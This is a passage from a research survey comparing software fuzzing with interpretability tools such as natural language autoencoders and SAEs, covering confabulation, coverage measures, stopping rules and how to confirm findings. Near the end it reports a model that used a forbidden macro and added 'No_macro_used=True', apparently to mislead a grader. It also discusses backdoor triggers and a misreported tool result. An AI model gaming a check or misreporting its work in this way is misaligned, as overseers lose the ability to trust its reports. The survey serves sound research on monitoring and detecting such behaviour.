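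Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims in descriptions stayed roughly flat over training. They also found a reason to expect training to reduce confabulation, since deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did. However, the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse trend when they retrained NLAs on three open models. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, which rose as reconstruction improved, with FVE correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. These results show that a rising FVE is not a sign of growing accuracy. They don't establish that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because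 two quantities that both rise over a training run tend to correlate, and part of the rise in the index is bad writing.

The descriptions still became more useful. In four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the assertions. Yet a judge model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently get most details wrong and still show what kind of text the model was processing.

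Lek and colleagues think the training objective is partly to blame, because it rewards a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess. In general, the smallest expected error is 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description, so true information earns no reward unless it makes *μ* longer.

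Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" in the description to identify "right". The table compares how often the judge chose the correct continuation under each method and how many assertions lacked support.

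| Model | Right continuation, standard NLA | Right continuation, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 96.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 96.0% | 95.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA confabulates less while remaining about as useful, so confabulation isn't simply an unavoidable part of describing well. But most of its assertions still lack support.

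### Whether reconstruction can tell true from false

If false claims made the reconstruction noticeably worse, users could at least treat the reconstructor as a rough oracle. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test gives the reconstructor the NLA's description of an activation and a rival description, and counts a win when the NLA's description produces a reconstruction closer to the true activation. This favours the NLA, since a human reader never has the true activation for comparison.

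When the alternatives were descriptions of activations from other conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the original description. In one conversation, for example, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Against these altered descriptions, the original won only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 47% to 73%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

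The size of the changes helps explain the result. Falsifying one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. So rewording a true description would usually worsen its score more than falsifying one of its claims.

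However, when labeling the claims, Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of assertions from the released NLA for the same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claims were often false too, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and we should expect a result near 50%. The study may therefore underestimate how well the reconstructor responds to truth. The study also tested only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's plans or intentions.

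Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the descriptions were true. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This figure is a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related check, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Correcting for that would raise the figure, very roughly, to 7%. Paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking the content words made it much worse, which suggests that it depends on the general subject.

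Other researchers, whose results Denamganaï summarises, tested how far the head start determines what an NLA later writes. They gave one NLA a normal head start and another a set of deliberately false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the two had almost the same FVE (0.70 and 0.68), but a judge model rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. The training had lowered the normal NLA's share from 21% and raised the other's from 0.08%.

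The same researchers found that training does remove wording that doesn't help reconstruction. They added a sentence to every starting description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. But many of the deliberately false descriptions still quoted the last word of the source text correctly, and that alone may have given the reconstructor a good start. These experiments used one small model and less training data than usual, and the Opus 4.6 figures suggest that NLAs for larger models are more accurate.

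### True information the model doesn't give

Even so, NLAs can reveal true things that a model doesn't say. The clearest evidence comes from model organisms altered to hint at a secret word but never state it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions in the altered models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues recovered the word for most of these organisms by describing how the altered model's activations differed from the original's.

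The secret word never appears in the text the model is reading, so these results count against the suspicion that an NLA merely rewrites that text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also suggests that the NLA isn't just guessing the word from hints. It found that NLA descriptions named the word most often at the start of the model's answer, before that answer had given any hints.

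Bazzani and Mossing also tested information that nobody had planted. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the native language of an essay's author, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the NLA for these tasks.

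NLAs did less well at explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked a judge to tell from the NLA descriptions whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. In an earlier study they cite, using NLAs was no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. This seriously limits the use of NLAs for finding deception, which depends partly on what the model would have said in other circumstances.

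They had more success in reducing false claims. After normal training, they added 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied this reward throughout training, though, the descriptions became vague. One description had named a Korean language programme but got many details wrong, and it was replaced by one about an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so the reward didn't directly make those claims more accurate.

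### Training the model so that its states can be checked

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the NLA. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the model's training. They try to read chosen facts from its activations, and training adjusts the model to make those facts easier to read. The objective is to minimise

*L*(language) + *w* · *L*(classifiers),

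where the first term measures how well the model predicts text, the second measures how badly the classifiers do, and *w* sets the balance. Once training ends, a researcher trains a new probe on the same facts and uses it to check what an NLA's descriptions claim about them.

Dingeto first tried this on small models that read artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. With ordinary models, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs, and the reconstruction depended on false wording. With RECAP models, newly trained NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

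The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. New NLAs stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP, up from near zero without it. The probes were more reliable, separating true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto then let an adversary rewrite the descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The RECAP probe still scored 0.95, while the ordinary one fell to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. RECAP made the model's text prediction slightly worse, by about 0.01 nats.

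RECAP resembles compiling a sanitizer into a program, because developers build the check in before the search begins. It could make some NLA claims much easier to trust if it works on larger models and on content more complicated than which words a text contains. But developers have to decide before training which facts to keep readable, so RECAP can't be used to check a description of a danger that nobody anticipated.

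## Guiding the search and deciding when to stop

A researcher with an NLA or an SAE still has to decide which prompts and activations to examine next, and when to stop. Fuzzers use coverage to choose which inputs to build on, and testers often use it to decide when to stop. Coverage is a natural guide for ordinary programs because a fuzzer can't find a bug in a line that never runs.

### How coverage guides a fuzzer

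A program's lines and branches exist before testing starts, and the compiler can number them. Suppose an image viewer has one branch for full-colour images and another for images that use a palette (a short numbered list of colours), and all the seeds are full-colour photographs.

1. The fuzzer takes a photograph and changes the byte that states the image type from 2 to 3.
2. The program runs the palette branch, say number 212, for the first time. It misreads some of the photograph as a palette, shows a garbled picture and ends normally.
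3. Nothing has crashed, but no earlier input had reached branch 212, so the fuzzer keeps the file.
4. The fuzzer makes further changes to this file. One of them gives the palette an impossible length, and the program crashes.

Without the third step, the fuzzer would have had to make both changes at once.

Running a line of code doesn't guarantee finding a bug in it. A line that divides 100 by *x* fails only when *x* is 0, so a test that sets *x* to 5 runs the line and misses the bug. But coverage at least shows the tester which code no test has run.

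Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. Code coverage meets these conditions, but its maximum is of limited use because some lines can never run, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that nobody can work out exactly which ones by analysing a real program's code alone.

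### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input usually ran 100% of a network's code while activating less than 10% of its neurons, the units that each compute one number. They proposed counting neurons instead. If out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* is a threshold, then

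neuron coverage = (number of neurons with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test input *x*) / (total number of neurons).

Suppose a network has four neurons, and two test inputs give these outputs.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first input covers A and C, so coverage is 50%. The second input adds B and raises coverage to 75%. A guided search would keep that input and look for one that activates D. But with a threshold of 0.25, the same two inputs cover all four neurons, and with a threshold of 0.75 they cover only A and B. Code coverage doesn't require choosing a threshold, because a line of code either runs or doesn't.

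DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, compares networks trained for the same task, such as steering a car from camera images. It starts with an image on which the networks agree, then adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that earlier inputs had not activated. The disagreement serves as a differential oracle. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons. One network correctly steered left on a road image but turned right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

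These results don't show that coverage helped, because DeepXplore also searched for disagreement directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults earlier studies credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Early experiments often added adversarial inputs to a set of ordinary ones and found that coverage rose. But coverage might have risen whatever inputs were added. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, using a finer measure that divides each neuron's range into sections and counts how many the inputs reach. On one image classifier, 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more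 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

They then compared test sets of equal size across nine model-dataset pairs. The five measures that count neurons or sections generally did not have even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that caused errors. Another measure, which scores how unusual a network's activations are relative to those on the training data, had at least a moderate positive correlation for more than half of the pairs.

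Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested what happens when a search deliberately raises coverage. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial images and added a term that favours more even activation across each layer. They used the modified methods to make 2,095 test sets of 100 images for eight networks. Using four thresholds, they calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success rate, of which only 2 were strong and positive and 33 were negative. As the weight on the added term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

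Some of that fall is unsurprising, since any second goal can interfere with the first. But a search can also raise coverage in ways that have little to do with testing. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with equal numbers of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8. Images of 8 tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so altering the other digits until the network classified them as 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

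Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, Llama 2 and T5. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added 5,000 slightly altered versions with either changes that caused errors or harmless noise. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. The difference was sometimes larger. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage in models of Llama 2's type rose by 0.041 with the error-causing texts and by 0.019 with the harmless ones. But with a threshold of 0.25, BERT's neuron coverage was already 100% on the original texts, so a search could not increase it.

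Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, so their measures could miss a neuron that was highly active at only one token. This matters for safety because a dangerous thought might appear only briefly.

They also ran a coverage-guided search much like a fuzzer's. It started with 1,000 texts, made small changes such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept the altered texts that raised coverage. Each version of the search generated 10,000 texts.

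| What guided the search | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neurons above or below their range in training | 1,815 |
| Neurons above their range in training | 1,801 |
| All three measures | 2,045 |

A search guided by neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than random changes did, a difference that could easily be chance. A search guided by all three measures found 29% more, so coverage can help. The gain is far smaller than in the earlier four-byte example, where feedback could ideally cut billions of tries to about a thousand.

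The two better single measures both detect unusual activations, which fits what Chen and colleagues found. These measures would be much less useful in a search that changes activations directly, because such a search can easily push any neuron outside its normal range.

### Why exercising every neuron isn't enough

Programmers write branches to separate cases that need different treatment, so an input that reaches a new branch usually makes the program do something new. Neurons don't separate cases as cleanly. Harel-Canada and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, so a photograph of a car covers it without testing anything about foxes. A network may also represent one concept with many neurons, none of which has to exceed the coverage threshold.

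Even if every neuron stood for one concept, covering all of them would not cover their combinations. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that has one neuron for noses and another for red, and that mistakes a clown's face for a car. An ordinary face covers the first neuron and a red car covers the second, so both are covered before anyone tests a red nose. If each of *n* neurons is either on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A single input that activates every neuron gives full coverage but tests only one of these patterns.

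Programs have a similar problem, since 30 independent yes-or-no branches allow more than a billion paths. But a test often runs only part of a program, and the untested part suggests where to look next. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) note in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that almost every test exercises almost every neuron in a neural network.

Their backdoor experiment shows that tests can reach full neuron coverage without exposing dangerous behavior. They trained a digit classifier to read any digit as 7 if the image had a white square in the corner. On 1,000 images without the square, neuron coverage with a threshold of zero was already 100%. Replacing up to a tenth of these with images that had the square barely changed neuron coverage at any of four thresholds.

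Measures of values outside the training range did rise when the square appeared, so they could help a search keep an image with the square once it had generated one. But a tester couldn't tell from a low score that such an image was missing, because the measures were also below 7% on the standard test sets for five networks with no planted backdoor.

### Counting SAE features instead

SAE features are better to count than neurons because each is more likely to correspond to one concept. A tester could define *feature coverage* as the share of an SAE's features that are active on at least one prompt. Because most features are exactly zero at any one token, the tester wouldn't need to choose a threshold, and coverage wouldn't reach 100% after a handful of prompts. For a fixed SAE, coverage would also never fall as prompts are added, wouldn't depend on their order, and would have a known maximum.

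A search could keep any prompt that activates a feature for the first time, much as the fuzzer kept the palette image. Features that never activate could show testers what their prompts have left out. If a feature for drug doses never activates, for example, they could add questions about medicine.

Full feature coverage would be much weaker evidence of a complete search than full code coverage is in fuzzing. Researchers train an SAE on a large body of text, and every feature that works at all is active somewhere in that text. Running the same text again would give nearly full coverage without finding anything new. A danger that never appears in the text may have no feature of its own. The list of features also depends on the SAE, since two SAEs trained on the same model can learn many different features.

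Tracking features one at a time also misses important combinations. One feature might indicate that a file contains an error, and another that the user trusts the model's reports. Neither is alarming alone, but a model planning to deceive the user might rely on both. An SAE with 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs. If 50 features are active at each token, each token covers 1,225 pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 7 million tokens. For groups of three, the minimum is about 19 billion tokens. The real numbers would be far higher because common combinations recur, and many others may never occur in sensible text.

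### Estimating what a search has not yet found

Some coverage measures for neural networks have no maximum, so testers can't tell from the score when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues examined one called Neural Coverage, which avoids thresholds by measuring how much the neurons' outputs vary. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs, with outputs of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing can lower the score. The measure's designers suggested ignoring inputs that lower the score, but then the same four inputs can score 62.5 or 100, depending on their order.

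Ecologists can estimate how many species they have missed without knowing the total, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies their method to fuzzing. If an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest has caught many species exactly once, there are probably many more to find. In Böhme's main example, each program input is like an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it causes a crash.

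The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows something new is

*U* = *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of runs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If 12 behaviours appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, the estimate is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%.

This works because a run picked at random from the 10,000 has a 12 in 10,000 chance of showing a behaviour that none of the other 9,999 showed. In general, if each run shows behaviour *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of behaviours seen exactly once in *n* runs is Σ *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that a run shows a behaviour absent from *n* − 1 earlier runs.

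Böhme ran AFL for a week on a widely used image library, with AddressSanitizer on. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million. AFL's display would have suggested the opposite, because the latest new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours but only 31 seconds old at 24 hours.

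No input crashed the library all week. A crash would have counted as a new species, so *U* is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. The estimate does not cover inputs that AFL could not have generated from its seeds.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths AFL could reach. For large *n*, the estimate is *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *S* is the number of paths found and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, this gave 4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70), or about 6,370. After a day it gave roughly 5,200, which was too low, because AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The 12-hour estimate was probably about 1,000 too high.

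### Whether the runs come from a fixed source

Good–Turing assumes that runs are random draws from an unchanging source. AFL breaks this assumption because each new seed changes what it generates next. Ten minutes into one campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% coverage after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. Most of the later predictions were within one percentage point. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a later study which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in adaptive fuzzing like AFL's. Underestimating this risk encourages testers to stop too early.

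Some internal searches fit the assumption better than AFL does. If a researcher keeps the question and noise strength fixed and draws new random noise each time, every run comes from the same source. The same is true of reading activations from randomly chosen user conversations, as long as neither the users nor the model changes. An optimising search that makes each new steering vector orthogonal to the earlier ones breaks the assumption by design. A researcher who follows up interesting leads also breaks it.

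Even a fixed source of test conversations may not represent what an attacker would type. If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in one conversation in a billion, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will correctly show that the next conversation is unlikely to contain the phrase, but an attacker who knows it can type it at any time.

Neighbouring activations also aren't independent draws. Suppose a researcher reads 50 tokens from each of 200 conversations, or 10,000 activations in all. Twelve topics each come up in only one conversation, but at several tokens. If the researcher counts by token, no topic has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new topic is zero. If they count by conversation, 12 topics have appeared once in 200 draws, which suggests one new topic about every 17 further conversations. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum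 Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* proposes changing the sampling unit in this way to test whether estimates for fuzzers are reliable, and the same check would work here.

### Whether the searcher can tell kinds apart

In fuzzing, code added to the program assigns each path a number, so a script can decide whether two inputs belong to the same species. Researchers have no agreed rule for deciding whether two internal states or two steered answers do. For example, most of Mack's vectors for the bomb-making request only reworded the refusal. The search would seem far from finished if each wording counted as a separate species, but nearly complete if all the refusals counted as one.

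NLA descriptions also contain false details, which can inflate the estimate. Suppose 12 real topics appear exactly once in 10,000 descriptions, but another 1% of the descriptions each contain an invented name that never recurs. A program that treats every new name as a new kind would count 112 kinds seen once and give an estimate of 1.12% instead of 0.12%. The invented names would keep the estimate at about 1% or higher even with more sampling. Grouping descriptions by broad theme would remove most of the invented kinds, but it might also put a dangerous plan in the same group as harmless ones.

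The features of a fixed SAE are easier to count. If 12 features were each active in exactly one of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, about one in every 830 further conversations should activate a feature for the first time. The estimate is sound here and could help a researcher decide whether more conversations are worth reading.

But it doesn't put an upper limit on the chance of finding something dangerous. Böhme's estimate covers crashes because a crash counts as a new species even on a familiar path. A deceptive answer might activate only features that have already appeared in honest ones. To get a similar limit, a researcher would need to include a check for danger in the definition of a kind. For instance, with a reliable check for when a model denies using information that it is using, the researcher could estimate the remaining chance of finding that one fault.

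*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes another stopping rule, which ends the campaign when coverage of potentially vulnerable code levels off. To use it inside a network, researchers would already have to know which features or directions might be dangerous, which is what an open-ended search is supposed to find out.

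## Confirming a single finding

After a search ends, someone has to check what it found. A fuzzer saves the input that caused each crash, so checking starts from a failure that anyone can repeat. But a researcher with an alarming description of an activation must first find out whether the description is true.

### From a saved input to a bug

Developers usually deal with a crash in five steps.

1. They run the saved input again and record the stack trace, a list of the functions that were active when the program stopped.
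2. They shrink the input by deleting parts of it, keeping each deletion that still leaves a crash.
3. They group crashes that seem to come from the same bug.
4. They look for the root cause, which is the mistake in the code that needs fixing.
5. They judge the severity, for instance whether an attacker could take over the program or only stop it.

Replaying is usually the easy part. Race conditions are an exception, since the result depends on which of two threads reaches the data first.

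*AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues) gives a two-line example of a shrunken input that crashes mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. The first line makes the name of an error type refer to ordinary text strings instead. The second calls a function that mruby doesn't have. To report the missing function, mruby creates a string instead of an error, treats the string's length, 32, as a memory address, and crashes when it reads from that address. Without the first line, mruby would report the error normally.

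Even with such a short input, an expert needed several days to find the cause, which was a missing check on the object's type. Most of the code involved was behaving correctly, and AddressSanitizer gave no new information. A crash can also come long after the mistake that causes it. In the terminal program screen, one crash happened about 28 million instructions after the point where the developers made their fix.

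The AURORA tool looks for the cause of a crash by comparing similar inputs. It varies the crashing input for several hours and keeps both the variants that crash and those that don't. It then searches for a simple condition that separates the two groups, preferably early in the run. For the mruby bug it had 1,928 crashing variants and 4,063 others, and one condition it found was that the object's type code was below 17. In mruby, strings have the code 16 and errors have the code 18. In tests on 24 bugs, an analyst using the tool would usually have reached the location of the fix after reading fewer than ten lines of code, though one Python bug would have taken 141. Blazytko and colleagues left out a 25th bug because it had no single root cause. The software's developers had fixed it by rewriting 500 lines in 20 files.

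A single bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) worked with more than 300,000 crashing inputs from only 50 bugs, or about 6,000 per bug. Comparing stack traces helps identify duplicates, but one bug can crash a program in several places. Blazytko and colleagues cite experiments in which common grouping rules produced far too many groups and also put different bugs together. GPTrace uses a language model to turn stack traces and AddressSanitizer reports into vectors, then groups similar ones. When several groupings seem about equally good, it chooses the one with the fewest groups, since a bug hidden in the wrong group will probably turn up again after developers fix the others.

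### Checks on an internal finding

A crash can be confirmed without being explained. mruby, for example, would have stopped whether or not anybody understood why. But saying that a model is planning to deceive someone already explains what was found, and as Šekrst and Geld argue, that explanation may be wrong even if it identifies the activation.

Plausible explanations are easy to produce. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the many comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results in AI research, where probes and SAEs have produced plausible findings from networks with random weights. Open-ended searches are especially prone to this problem. A researcher who tests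 10,000 meaningless features at the 5% significance level should expect about 500 of them to pass.

Running the same method on a randomised copy of the network can expose some of these false findings. Researchers have several further checks for the rest.

1. Repeat the reading on related inputs, including some on which it should disappear.
2. Change the internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the finding predicts.
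3. Make a random change of the same size, in case any disturbance would have had that effect.
4. Look for the same thing with a method that works differently.
5. Search the training data for a possible cause.

### An English prompt and a Russian answer

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. This was visible from the outputs alone, but the cause was unclear.

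Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka", an obvious possible cause, with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This test was a little like shrinking a crashing input, because it showed that the failure didn't depend on that word. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its testing before release, describes signs of Russian earlier in the prompt than "vodka". A description of the activation at the word "next" already included the phrase "the text opens with Russian".

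The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. NLA descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the possibility that the NLA was mentioning foreign languages at random. The researchers also used an SAE, in which a feature associated with "Russia" and "Moscow" also became active at the word "next". The SAE doesn't write text, so it is unlikely to have invented the same detail as the NLA.

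These readings suggested that the model was fixated on guessing the user's native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, which would reward this guessing. They later found such examples. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because it predicted unusual examples that exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. It still doesn't prove that the examples caused the switching. Retraining the model without them would be a more direct test.

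If the explanation is right, the five transcripts are duplicates in the fuzzing sense, because one mistake in the data caused what looked like five different failures.

### An answer that contradicted the tool

In another test, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. SAE features related to deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

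They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the model's output. The graph showed two competing influences on the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, but a feature for numbers ending in 91 had become active while the model was still reading the problem. The model had worked out its own answer before it called the tool, and that answer had the stronger influence. NLA descriptions suggested the same explanation. They didn't mention deception until the model was giving the false report.

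Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive but had afterwards recognised that its report was misleading. The evidence that it recognised this is weaker. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" But a simulated user might question any result, so the researchers would also need to run the test with a tool that works properly.

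The attribution graph is also only an estimate. Suppressing the feature for 91 and seeing whether the model then reported 492 would test the explanation more directly. Even so, the second method changed the finding from a suspected lie to a model relying on its own arithmetic. By contrast, finding the root cause of a crash can show that the bug is more or less serious, but not that the program didn't crash.

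### Which checks come closest to a crash

The checks most like a crash give results that don't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation. For example, to test whether a misleading mark had caused a model's wrong answer, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark and asked the question again. The answer either changed or stayed the same, and anyone with the model could repeat the test. But if the model's output is sampled at random, the answer may differ from run to run, so the result may be a rate of how often it changes, just as a crash that depends on a race condition happens in only some runs.

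When a fault is traced to training data, other people can also inspect the same examples. Motives are harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was once told to do a task without macros, but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone can verify both by reading the script. NLA descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader, which seems likely but is still an interpretation.

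An interpretation can become much more credible when it passes several checks. Suppose one in ten alarming interpretations is correct, and a correct one is five times as likely to pass a check as a false one. The odds that an alarming interpretation is correct start at 1 to 9, and each check it passes multiplies them by five.

- After one check, the odds are 5 to 9, a probability of 36%.
- After two, they are 25 to 9, or 74%.
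- After three, they are 125 to 9, or 93%.

This calculation assumes the checks are independent. An NLA and an SAE applied to the same activation might both give wrong results because of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an NLA and the training data.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Steering can test whether a reading describes something that affects the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about a carrot. The NLA's description at the end of the first line indicated that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit".

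1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations.
3. They took the difference Δ between the two and added it to the model's activation *h* at the end of the line, which gave *h* + α‖*h*‖Δ/‖Δ‖.
4. The model wrote the second line.

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

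The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely without changing a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit didn't name any number. But the original behaviour was fragile. It varied with the size of the reward, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

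*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) gives a clearer comparison with random changes. Vitenko edited an NLA's prediction of what a small reasoning model would write next, then steered the model once, at a paragraph break. The table shows how often the next paragraph opened with doubt about the work so far.

| Change | Breaks before an ordinary paragraph | Breaks before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
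| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting that the solution continues | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect its text described, and the random vector did little. Vitenko kept the edits weak because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

Two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also compares steering vectors with control vectors that disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts just as much. Steering towards a behaviour had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the control vectors' effect stayed near zero.

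### What a successful steering test leaves open

A successful test shows that a vector can control behaviour, but not that the NLA's description was accurate. One description that Vitenko prints quotes a sentence that doesn't appear in the model's reasoning, and Vitenko didn't test whether handwritten text would have worked just as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding a way to control a concept from showing that the model itself uses it.

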